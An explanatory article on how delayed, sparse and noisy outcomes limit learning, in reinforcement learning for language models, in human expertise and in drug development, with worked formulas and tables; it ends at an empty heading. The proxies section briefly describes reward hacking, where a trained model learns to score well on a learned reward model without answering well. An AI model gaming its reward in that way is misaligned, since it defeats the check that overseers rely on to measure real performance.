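# Verification delay and credit assignment in professions with slow outcomes

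## What verification delay and credit assignment are

Verification delay is the calendar time between making a decision and being able to see whether it succeeded. A chess player waits an hour or two, but a drug developer, a school reformer or an investor in private companies may wait ten years, making many more decisions before learning how the first one turned out. The delay limits how fast people, and now AI systems, can improve by learning from results.

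In an invented but ordinary case, a chemistry team at a drug company has two promising compounds left in the spring of 2026 and money to develop one. It picks compound A after an afternoon's meeting. Two years of laboratory and animal tests follow, then a year of safety trials in volunteers, then eighteen months of trials in patients to find a dose. The last trial compares the drug with the existing treatment. Recruiting the patients takes three years, and following them until enough have died to allow a comparison takes another four. In the autumn of 2037 the statisticians unseal the list of who received which treatment and find that patients on compound A lived no longer than the others. The verification delay, from the choice of compound to this result, is about eleven and a half years.

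The company now knows that the drug failed, but not why. Since 2026 it has also chosen a dose, a type of patient, a manufacturing method and a treatment to compare against. The compound may have been sound and the dose too low. Compound B might have done even worse, but nobody ever gave it to a patient. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many earlier decisions caused a later result, and by how much. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who described it in 1961.

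There is a strict way to define the credit due to a decision. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, writes it as a difference between two futures. In simplified form:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(a) - R(a') \mid \text{same starting situation}\right]$$

Here R(a) is the final result after the decision actually taken, R(a′) is the result after some stated alternative, and E is the average over chance. Whatever happens after the decision must follow the same rules in both cases. A programmer can often measure this quantity directly by saving the machine's state, running it after one action, restoring it, and running it after the other. The drug company cannot go back to the spring of 2026 and try the alternative. Records alone are a poor substitute. Zhang gives a small example in which an unrecorded circumstance determines every choice,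 so the same records fit both a world in which the choice helped and one in which it did harm.

Learners often credit a result to whatever happened last. Pignatelli and colleagues note that most standard methods in their field do this, and so reinforce actions close to the result even when a much earlier action decided it. A drug company with the same habit would blame a drug's failure on the people who ran the final trial. Language models have trouble here too. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had models run a simulated wholesale business in which short deliveries made customers cut their orders weeks later. The models linked the cuts to the short deliveries in writing in 21.4% of the relevant quarters, and in only 3.7% did they also protect every customer within three days.

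### Length, delay, number and noise

People who call a profession "slow" may mean any of four things, and the remedies differ.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines the length of a task, or task horizon, as the number of successive decisions or actions needed to complete it. Others measure it in working hours. Verification delay is the wait for a verdict on the work, which is separate from the task's length. Machine learning researchers usually count this delay in steps, which hides how much time passes. Ten thousand steps of a computer game can pass in a minute, while a dozen steps of a drug programme take a decade.

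Learning also depends on the number of independent results each year. A bank that grants thousands of mortgages waits years to learn which borrowers default, but once the first cohort matures, it receives thousands of results every year. It learns a good deal, though always about the lending rule it used years ago. A government that reforms its civil service once waits as long for a single result. Twenty investments that all collapse in one market crash are not independent, so they are closer to one result than to twenty.

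Finally, noise is the part of a result that is due to luck. A good decision can turn out badly and a bad one well, so the noisier the results are, the more of them a learner needs. Pignatelli and colleagues note that their field often confuses delayed rewards with sparse ones. Actions may affect a delayed reward all the time, but the effect shows up late. When rewards are sparse, most actions make no difference to the outcome, either because success is rare or because chance outweighs the effect of the action.

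The four come apart in the following comparison, whose figures are illustrative.

| | A week of programming | A five-minute investment decision |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task | 40 hours, hundreds of steps | 5 minutes, one step |
| Delay of the result | Seconds, once the tests run | About 10 years |
| Independent results a year | Thousands, for a model running in many copies | Perhaps 5 to 10 |
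| Noise in each result | Low: the same program passes the same tests | High: rivals, markets and luck all intervene |

The programming looks much harder than the investment decision if we compare only task length, the first row, but it is much easier to learn from its results. Chen and colleagues report that the length of task leading models can complete has grown roughly exponentially from one generation to the next. That growth concerns only the first row, so it is weak evidence that the same training will work for the investment decision.

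### How a language model learns from checked answers

Outcome-based training improves decisions by rewarding their results, whatever the reasoning behind them. Its usual form for AI models is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. Training adjusts the model's policy, which is the rule that turns a situation into an action. A reward is verifiable when an automatic check computes it. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a version in which a checking function replaces the usual learned model of human preferences.

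*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training procedure for a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In each round of training, the model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A fixed rule then grades them. In mathematics, the rule compares the final answer, which the model must put in a box, with the known solution. In programming, a compiler runs the code against prepared tests. Correct answers earn a reward, as does following the required layout.

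The next step compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Answer i has reward r and advantage A, which is how far its reward is above or below the group's mean, measured in standard deviations. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and all follow the layout. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to make the words of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

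DeepSeek-AI repeated this for 10,400 rounds of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million graded answers. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Gains of this kind call for some caution. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) re-examined several widely cited results. They found that the gaps between trained and untrained models shrank a lot or vanished when both got the same number of attempts and the test questions were not in the training data. They still conclude that the method works where answers can be checked.

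The method assigns credit crudely, giving every word of an answer the same advantage, including the mistakes in a right answer and the sound steps in a wrong one. This still works because, over millions of attempts, bad steps turn up more often in answers that fail. The approximation gets worse as tasks get longer. Zhang observes that when a model works as an agent, using software tools over 10 to 100 or more turns, a single wrong call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

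Mathematics and programming came first in this kind of training because, as *Future-as-Label* (2026) explains, a machine can check correctness automatically in these fields. The check also takes little compute, depends very little on luck, and can be repeated as often as the computers allow. DeepSeek-AI had the model write 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 rounds of training, so the 10,400 rounds make 650 batches. These must run one after another, since the model that writes each batch has already learned from the one before. If the answers were investment decisions that took ten years to judge, all the decisions in a batch could wait for their results at the same time, but the 650 batches would still take 6,500 years. Trainers can reduce the delay by reusing old records of decisions or by making far fewer and larger changes to the model, but they would have to reduce it enormously for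 the training to be practical.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning will work for the cases in between, where a result takes hours or days. *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, sets out both sides. The hopeful argument is that many expected mathematics to need a grader for every intermediate step, but rewarding final answers on a larger scale worked better. However, reinforcement learning has always needed many attempts at similar problems, and people can run fewer attempts in parallel when problems are harder and more physical. Lambert leans slightly towards pessimism.

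### Why people face the same problem

A nurse or an investor also has a policy in this sense, made up of habits and hunches shaped by experience. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when such hunches deserve trust, because Kahneman had spent his career on errors of intuition and Klein on the skill of people such as fire commanders. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The surroundings must be regular, so that early signs go with later events, and the person must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

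Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Researchers found that experienced nurses could spot infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not explain how at first, but through careful interviews the researchers identified a set of signs, some of them missing from the medical literature. The signs did indicate infection, and each nurse soon learned from the test results and the course of the illness whether she had been right.

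Stock pickers do not meet the conditions. Kahneman and Klein argue that if public information could predict how a share will do, the price would already reflect it. Faster feedback would therefore not help much, because there is nothing to learn. The two also explain experts' failure at long-range political forecasting this way. Delay matters more in their account of finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who get ample feedback on short-term tasks but only "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on their long-term judgments. Those three words correspond closely to delay, number and noise. These professionals become overconfident because they mistake success at short-term tasks for skill in long-term judgment.

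"Slow" describes tasks more than whole professions. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well. The evidence is also hard to interpret, because Kahneman and Klein drew on a comparison of occupations that differ in many ways, and no experiment in their article varies the delay while holding the rest constant. Poor judgment in a slow profession might come from delayed feedback, or from an environment that nobody could predict even with fast feedback.

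Comparisons of statistical formulas with professionals suggest that slow and noisy fields often do contain patterns that can be learned. In a review of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cite, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, formulas predicted better than professionals in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. A formula can capture weak regularities in pooled records and apply them consistently, which is hard for a single practitioner who has far fewer cases to learn from.

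Prompt feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients he had picked out, and his hunches kept coming true.

### Proxies

Anyone who cannot wait for the true outcome has to use an earlier measure, called a proxy. In medicine, this is called a surrogate endpoint. For example, a trial may measure whether a tumour shrank instead of how long the patient lived. Schools use test scores, and funds use estimates of what their unsold companies are worth. For AI models, a proxy may be a grade against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Even a programming test is a proxy for whether software does what its users need. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a substantial share of reported successes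 on a well-known programming benchmark came from weak tests or leaked answers. But programming's quick proxy is usually close to the true outcome, which is partly why programming is a fast field.

For any proxy, we can ask how well it predicts the outcome and whether it still does so once people or models optimize for it.

The usual measure of how well a proxy predicts the true outcome is its predictive validity, the correlation between the proxy's score and that outcome across candidates. Nobody can find it by introspection. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and interviews, and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed the assessments had negligible validity, yet he remained just as certain about each new candidate.

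The second question needs separate evidence, because a correlation measured when nobody was optimizing for the proxy may not hold once people do. When DeepSeek-AI trained its model on mathematics and programming, it chose not to use a learned reward model, which is a second network trained to score answers. Under large-scale training, the model being trained learns to score well without answering well, which researchers call reward hacking. For general conversation, where no automatic check exists, DeepSeek-AI did use a learned reward model, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking.

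Another defence is to recheck the proxy during training. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) studies a task whose real test, an experiment in training a model, costs too much to run at every step. The reward comes from a predictor of the experiment's gain, which the researchers correct by occasionally running some of the experiments. This works only if some true results arrive before training ends. A drug company choosing between two compounds in 2026 will not have its results until 2037.

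## How late and sparse results limit learning

The drug company's result in 2037 will be a single number for a whole chain of decisions. Training a language model with a single reward at the end of a long task has the same limitation. In this case, the learning rule is simple enough to write out in full.

### One reward for every action

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action a in each situation s, and it depends on the model's parameters, θ. One attempt at a task, τ, is a sequence of T situations and actions that ends in a single reward, R(τ). Training tries to raise the average reward:

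$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

The parameters do not affect what a given sequence of events earns, only how likely the sequence is. Its probability is a product in which the model's choices alternate with the world's responses, p:

$$P_\theta(\tau) = p(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

To see how J responds to a small change in θ, take the derivative, using the rule that the derivative of P equals P times the derivative of log P. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The world's responses do not contain θ, so they drop out, and the model can learn without knowing how the world works. This leaves the policy gradient:

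$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

Each term in the sum is the change in parameters that would make one action more likely. R(τ) is outside the sum, so it multiplies all T terms equally. Trainers usually subtract the average reward from R(τ) first, which reduces noise without changing the expected update. DeepSeek-AI's comparison of 16 answers is a version of this called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the formula with a separate weight for each action and point out that GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same weight.

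The rule is right on average, but its noise grows with the number of decisions. Suppose a task consists of T separate decisions, and the learner makes each one by tossing a coin between a good option, which adds 1 to the final result, and a bad one, which subtracts 1. Nothing else affects the result. To credit one decision, the rule multiplies its value, +1 for good or −1 for bad, by the final result. The product averages 1, which is the correct credit, but in any single attempt it also includes the effects of the other T − 1 decisions, which add noise with a variance of T − 1. To bring the standard error down to half the true credit, the learner needs 4(T − 1) attempts. That is 36 attempts for ten decisions, 396 for a hundred and 3,996 for a thousand.

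Language models act in far longer sequences. Zhang cites a software engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

### How many results one decision needs

Most professions have luck to deal with as well. Suppose an organisation wants to know whether one change in how it decides improves its results by 0.1 standard deviations. It assigns cases at random to the old way and the new way. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (in a two-sided test) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula for the number of results in each arm is:

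$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2}{d^2} = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

Here d is the size of the improvement in standard deviations, and the two z values come from the normal distribution. The two arms together need about 3,140 results, which takes about 63 years at 50 results a year.

An improvement of 0.1 standard deviations can be valuable. If 10% of projects succeed, it raises the success rate to 13%, which is nearly a third more successes. For a yes-or-no result, the required sample is a little larger, about 1,770 projects per arm. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so big improvements can be detected much sooner.

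| Improvement | Results needed, both arms | Time at 50 a year | Time at 5,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 3,140 | 63 years | 7.5 months |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 786 | 16 years | 8 weeks |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 126 | 2.5 years | 9 days |

These times leave out the wait for each result. They also cover a single question, while the drug company had at least five choices to judge.

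Information theory sets a ceiling on how much any learner could extract. The information in a yes-or-no result with success rate p is at most:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2 (1-p)$$

A result that can only be success or failure provides 1 bit of information on average when the two are equally likely, but only 0.47 bits when one of them has a probability of 0.1. Fifty results of the second kind in a year provide at most about 23 bits, and much of that reflects luck.

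Rare success is a particular problem for GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. *Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* (2026) calls this "signal starvation". If each answer succeeds with probability p, a group of n answers has a 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing both successes and failures. With 16 answers, about 81% of groups are useful at a 10% success rate, 15% at 1% and under 2% at 0.1%.

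### Delay without scarcity

The 63-year wait is due entirely to the scarcity of results. If each result also took ten years to arrive, the organisation would wait about 73 years. With the same delay but 5,000 results a year, it would wait less than eleven years. A ten-year delay therefore slows learning much less than scarce results do, at least when the question is fixed in advance and conditions don't change.

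In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) worked out how much delay reduces the performance of a learner that must keep making decisions while it waits for results. They measure the loss as regret, which is the total reward the best single fixed strategy would have earned minus what the learner earned. The effect of delay on regret depends on how outcomes are generated.

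In a stochastic problem, each option's results come from a fixed distribution, like draws from an urn that nobody refills with different balls. Here delay adds to regret:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \le \mathbb{E}[R_n^{\text{no delay}}] + \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[G_i^*]$$

Δ is how much worse option i is than the best option on average, and G* is the largest number of results for that option that are outstanding at once. The proof uses an algorithm that keeps a queue of results for each option and runs an ordinary learning method, built for instant feedback, as a subroutine. When this method selects an option, the algorithm supplies a result from that option's queue. If the queue is empty, the algorithm keeps choosing that option in the real world until a result comes in. The method works as it would without delay because each option's results are independent draws from the same distribution.

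In an adversarial problem, results may follow any pattern at all, including one that an opponent has chosen to mislead the learner. A draw from last year no longer stands in for one from today, and the queue fails. Joulani and colleagues instead run many copies of the learning method side by side. Each copy makes one decision, then sits idle until that decision's result arrives. If the method's regret over n decisions without delay is at most f(n), the copies together have a regret of at most:

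$$(G^* + 1)\; f\!\left(\frac{n}{G^* + 1}\right)$$

Suppose an investor makes 50 decisions a year for forty years, each with a payoff between 0 and 1 that arrives ten years later. Up to 500 results are outstanding at any time. If payoffs are stochastic and one of two strategies is worse by 0.1 per decision, delay adds at most 50 to regret over the 2,000 decisions. In the adversarial case, the investor needs 501 copies of the learning algorithm, each of which makes only about four decisions. Typical regret bounds without delay grow with the square root of the number of decisions, so, ignoring constants, the bound would be about 45 without delay and about 1,000 with it, which is half the maximum that 2,000 decisions could earn.

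*Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) extends the analysis to tasks of several steps. When the learner can also see what its rejected options would have earned, its regret grows as √(K + D), where K is the number of attempts and D is the sum of all the delays. The investor's figures again give about 1,000. When the learner sees only the results of its own choices, and costs may follow any pattern, the guaranteed limit on regret is of order (K + D)^(2/3). This limit is uninformative for the investor because it comes to about 10,000, which is more than there is to lose.

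These are upper limits on regret for particular algorithms. Joulani and colleagues believe the contrast between delay adding to regret and multiplying it is real, but they had matching lower limits only for learners that see every option's result. Their stochastic result also assumes that the length of a delay is independent of the outcome. This assumption fails in lending, because a bad mortgage may default in its third year, while a good one is confirmed only by the last payment. A bank that learns from the first results to arrive will therefore think its loans are worse than they are.

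### Why delay costs more in practice

The stochastic result is reassuring because it assumes a short, fixed list of options. Chemists instead design the next compound after learning how the last one failed, so each round of ideas depends on the results of the one before. With a ten-year delay, a chemist gets four rounds in a forty-year career, however many compounds the company tests in parallel. The need to wait for one round's results before starting the next also explains the earlier figure of 6,500 years for training on investment decisions.

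Conditions also change while people wait for results. A drug trial designed in 2026 compares the drug with that year's standard treatment, which doctors may have stopped using by 2037. More results from the same period do not help, since they all reflect the same outdated conditions.

The learner changes too. A laboratory that replaces its model twice a year would receive the verdict on a ten-year decision some twenty versions later. Learning from the actions of an earlier policy is called off-policy learning, and the textbook correction is importance weighting. It counts each old result more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to act that way, and less heavily if it would have been less likely:

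$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The weights make the average correct, but each weight is a product of the ratios at every step, so a few old attempts dominate the rest in long sequences. If the two policies differ only mildly, with each ratio equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.8, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 with every step. Dividing the number of old results by the average squared weight gives a rough estimate of how many fresh results they are worth. For attempts of ten steps, 1,000 old results are worth about 680 fresh ones. At a hundred steps they are worth about 20, and at a thousand steps practically none.

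Trainers reduce the noise by capping the ratios, as Tan and colleagues do. Capping also distorts the average, so it works only while the two policies remain close. If the old policy never took an action, its records contain no results for that action to reweight.

Large archives may not make up for late and sparse results. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested methods that learn entirely from stored records, using datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. Many of the methods still levelled off well below the best possible performance, and the researchers suspect that the main reason was the length of the tasks.

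### Learning from the final result alone

The coin-tossing example was generous in one respect, since a good decision always raised the score a little. In many tasks one mistake ruins everything. *h1* (2025) analyses a simplified model of such tasks, in which a model must get H steps right in a row and earns a reward of 1 only if it does. The chance of a reward is the product of the chances of getting each step right:

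$$s_H = \prod_{j=1}^{H} \sigma_j$$

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task in 35% of attempts and a hundred-step task in about one attempt in 38,000. At 50 attempts a year, it would complete the hundred-step task about once every 750 years. *h1* proves that the number of attempts needed for each update grows exponentially with the number of steps. The improvement from a noise-free update also shrinks exponentially.

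A learner can avoid this problem by starting with short tasks and lengthening them as it improves, which *h1* does by chaining short problems together. In the simplified model, this is equivalent to rewarding every step. Starting out competent also helps a great deal. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps in 37% of attempts, so it can learn plenty from final results alone.

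In actual training, long tasks usually demand harder reasoning as well as more steps. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a paper accepted at the machine learning conference ICML. They built tasks with identical decision rules and reasoning, and varied only the number of actions needed to finish. In Sudoku, for example, more empty cells mean more moves. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a short note on the experiment, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and the tasks also included the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

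Increasing task length alone was enough to destabilise training. According to WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), an automated summary of the study, performance on the longer tasks collapsed rather than just improving more slowly. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the two difficulties in the mathematics above: finding any successful sequence and working out which actions deserve credit for it.

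Two changes made training stable again: letting the model take several steps in a single action, such as filling three cells at once, and breaking the goal into parts that a program can check, such as one completed 3×3 block. Models trained on shorter tasks could also handle longer ones. WisPaper reports that a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45, although it struggled when a puzzle required a technique it hadn't seen in training.

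This is good evidence that length matters in itself, though it comes from small models and mostly from puzzles in which the same move always has the same effect. Transfer from short tasks to long ones is less certain. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained the same small model on four-step workflows until it completed them perfectly. The model then completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and none of the sixteen-step ones. Even when the researchers gave it a correct history of the earlier steps, its accuracy on steps after the fourth was 68.8% in the eight-step workflows and 50.4% in the sixteen-step ones. At 68.8% accuracy per step, the chance of getting four steps in a row right is 22%, close to the observed 25%, and at 50.4% the chance of getting twelve in a row right is almost zero.

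Credit assignment cannot explain this failure, because the training showed the model the correct action at every step. The longer workflows also had more material for the model to keep track of, so the number of steps may not be the whole cause. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the number of steps in a task with the amount of text a model can attend to, because the two are independent. The two experiments' results may differ because a late move in Sudoku follows the same rules as an early one, whereas the later stages of a workflow can require something new.

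*Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* argues that training on final results alone can work for long tasks. It attributes failures to trainers' shortcuts, such as shortening tasks, discarding hard problems, making too few attempts at each task, using outdated records and substituting other rewards. These shortcuts deprive the model being trained of complete attempts in which it makes a mistake and recovers. The model in *h1* treats the first error as fatal, so the possibility of recovery is a fair objection to it. If the argument is right, the solution is to train on many fresh, full-length attempts, which are scarcest in professions with slow outcomes.

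It is still unsettled how fast the amount of training needed grows with task length in general. The forum post *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* finds that the experimental evidence is inconclusive and that theory weakly favours growth.

### Dividing up the credit

Researchers have developed many methods for replacing the single shared reward with separate credit for each action. Zhang counts 56 published for language models between January 2024 and July 2026. Most build on one of a few ideas, the oldest of which is the value function.

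A value function, V(s), estimates the average final result from a given situation onwards. The credit for an action is the difference between the expected result after taking it and the expected result before. In practice, trainers often approximate this by the change in V from one situation to the next, with the actual result as the last value. Added up over an attempt, these changes cancel except at the two ends:

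$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \right] = R - V(s_1)$$

The credits therefore add up to the gap between the result and what the learner expected at the start. Suppose the drug company puts the chance of success at 10% when it chooses compound A in 2026, and at 30% after an encouraging dose trial in 2030. The drug fails in 2037. The period up to 2030 gets +20 points and the period after it gets −30, for a total of −10. The blame falls on the years when the bad news arrived, even if the mistake came earlier. The true credits would emerge only over thousands of drug programmes, as good and bad news balanced out.

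Tan and colleagues note that a value function for a language model may need a second network as large as the model itself, and that its estimates are badly biased when rewards are rare and distant. Methods that train a value function on its own later estimates can also pass errors back from each step to the one before it. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) lists this accumulation of bias among the known difficulties of long tasks.

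Tan and colleagues avoid a second network by using hindsight. Their method, HCAPO, asks how much more likely an action looks once the successful ending is known. In principle, the credit for an action is the final reward, reduced somewhat for distance from the end, multiplied by this ratio:

$$\rho_t = \frac{h(a_t \mid s_t, s_{\text{final}})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The ratio divides the action's probability given that the attempt ended in the final situation by its probability under the policy. If a shopping agent had to open a page to find the right product, that action is more likely given the ending, so its credit rises, while a pointless detour is less likely and loses credit.

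To estimate the ratio, HCAPO has the model complete a set of attempts, then adds the successful ending to the prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. It divides each action's score by the average score for the attempt. If four actions score 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is 0.4 and the ratios are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. HCAPO caps extreme ratios, converts the resulting credits into advantages and adds them to the ordinary GRPO advantage. In successful attempts, it discards negative corrections to avoid penalizing actions that may have been harmless.

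With a seven-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised the success rate on WebShop from 66.1% to 73.8%. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it raised the rate from 77.6% to 91.4%, and to 96.9% when it also spread credit over neighbouring steps.

Before capping, the ratios average exactly 1, so they redistribute credit within an attempt without adding any. If failure earns a reward of zero, every step of a failed attempt also gets zero hindsight credit. In a field where 90% of projects fail, HCAPO would have no credit to distribute among the steps of those projects. The ratio is also only the model's estimate of what success required. Zhang classes such ratios as proxies unless researchers check them against actual continuations or interventions.

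Step-level judges grade each action as it happens. The judge may be a process reward model (a second network trained to score intermediate steps) or a general language model given grading instructions. Tan and colleagues object that process reward models depend on costly human labels, pick up noise and work poorly on unfamiliar problems. In software, researchers can check a judge by rerunning attempts from a saved point partway through, but the drug company cannot do this.

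Even perfect credit assignment would not make slow outcomes manageable in the two-arm comparison, which needs 3,140 results. Its arms differ in only one decision and cases are assigned to them at random, so nobody has to work out what caused a difference between them. At 50 results a year, the answer still takes about 63 years, plus the wait for the last result.

A value function can shorten the 63 years needed for the comparison by removing predictable noise. If it explains half the variation in results from facts known before the decision, the comparison needs half as many results, which take about 31 years to collect. Predictions are weaker in noisy fields. A prediction with a correlation of 0.3 with the result explains only 9% of the variation and shortens the 63 years to 57.

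Value functions and judges can also estimate a result long before it arrives. The company's estimate for compound A rose from 10% to 30% in 2030, seven years before the drug failed, and training could have used that rise as a reward. But the 30% estimate was based on what happened to earlier drugs after similar dose trials, and the company could not check it against compound A's own result until 2037.

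## Laboratory scores in place of patient benefit in drug discovery

By the time the drug company chose between compounds A and B in the spring of 2026, its chemists had rejected thousands of others without giving any of them to a patient. They judged the compounds by laboratory scores, such as how tightly a compound bound to a protein or how much it helped sick mice. These scores are a proxy for the true outcome, which is benefit to patients.

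### From target to approved drug

A programme usually starts with a target, a protein or other molecule that the disease seems to depend on. Chemists screen a library of compounds for any that act on the target, then improve the best ones by making and testing variants. The compounds that remain go through animal tests and human trials, as compound A did. Phase I checks safety, phase II looks for the first signs of benefit in patients, often through a surrogate endpoint, and phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. A regulator then reviews the evidence.

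The durations below come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* and cover 2011 to 2020. The success rates, for 2014 to 2023, come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

| Stage | Average duration | Share that moves on | Left of 100 that entered phase I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 47% | 47 |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28% | 13 |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 55% | 7.2 |
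| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 92% | 6.7 |

The overall success rate in clinical development is 6.7%, down from an earlier 7.9%, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, which counts 10,954 programmes. The rate ranges from 19.1% for blood diseases to 4.5% for respiratory diseases. Clinical development took a total of 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports longer trials and an extra three months between one trial and the next.

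On these averages, a company waits 5.9 years from the start of a compound's first trial to learn whether it seems to work, and 9.2 years for firm evidence. The company chose the compound before that trial and the target earlier still. Most drugs that fail in people had looked good in the laboratory, since otherwise companies would not have tested them in people. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* found that only 5% of treatments tested in animals win approval for human use.

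### What a slightly better test is worth

The industry analyst Jack Scannell has argued for years that the quality of these early tests matters more than their number. In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022) call anything that scores candidates a decision tool, including a binding test, a mouse study, an AI model or a committee's gut feeling. They measure a tool's predictive validity by how well its scores correlate with the drugs' usefulness in people. They claim that raising this correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 can often improve the chance of picking a useful drug more than testing ten times as many candidates, and sometimes more than testing a hundred times as many.

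A simple model shows where this comes from. Measure the score S and the true benefit B in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Then:

$$B = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon$$

Here ε is everything about the benefit that the score misses. It averages zero whatever the score. If the company tests N candidates and develops the top scorer, the expected benefit is therefore:

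$$\mathbb{E}[B_{\text{top}}] = \rho \; \mathbb{E}[\max(S_1, \dots, S_N)]$$

The expected maximum is 3.24 for 1,000 draws, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.38 for 100,000. Multiplying by the correlation gives the expected benefit of the winner:

| Correlation | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |
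| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 |

With 1,000 candidates, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the expected benefit from 1.62 to 1.94. Testing ten times as many candidates at 0.5 gives 1.93, and testing a hundred times as many gives 2.19, so on this measure the hundredfold claim fails at 0.5. It does hold for weaker tests, since going from 0.2 to 0.3 with 1,000 candidates gives the same expected benefit as testing about a million at 0.2. The expected benefit is the correlation multiplied by the expected maximum score, which grows very slowly with the number of candidates N, roughly as √(2 ln N).

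Scannell and colleagues instead calculate the probability that the chosen candidate is good enough to work in people. If one candidate in 1,000 is good enough and the company tests 10,000, raising the correlation between laboratory scores and patient benefit from 0.4 to 0.5 increases this probability from 5% to 10%. Testing about 40 times as many candidates would have the same effect. In their financial model, raising the correlation by 0.1 is worth nearly as much as doubling the profit on every drug launched.

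One good test works better than several mediocre tests run in a row. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, modelled a search in which a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a validity of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened, while three tests with a validity of 0.6, equally correlated with each other, find one for every 70. Adding a second test can even lower the odds that a chosen candidate is good, if it mostly repeats the first test and has little connection with results in patients.

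### What the normal distribution hides

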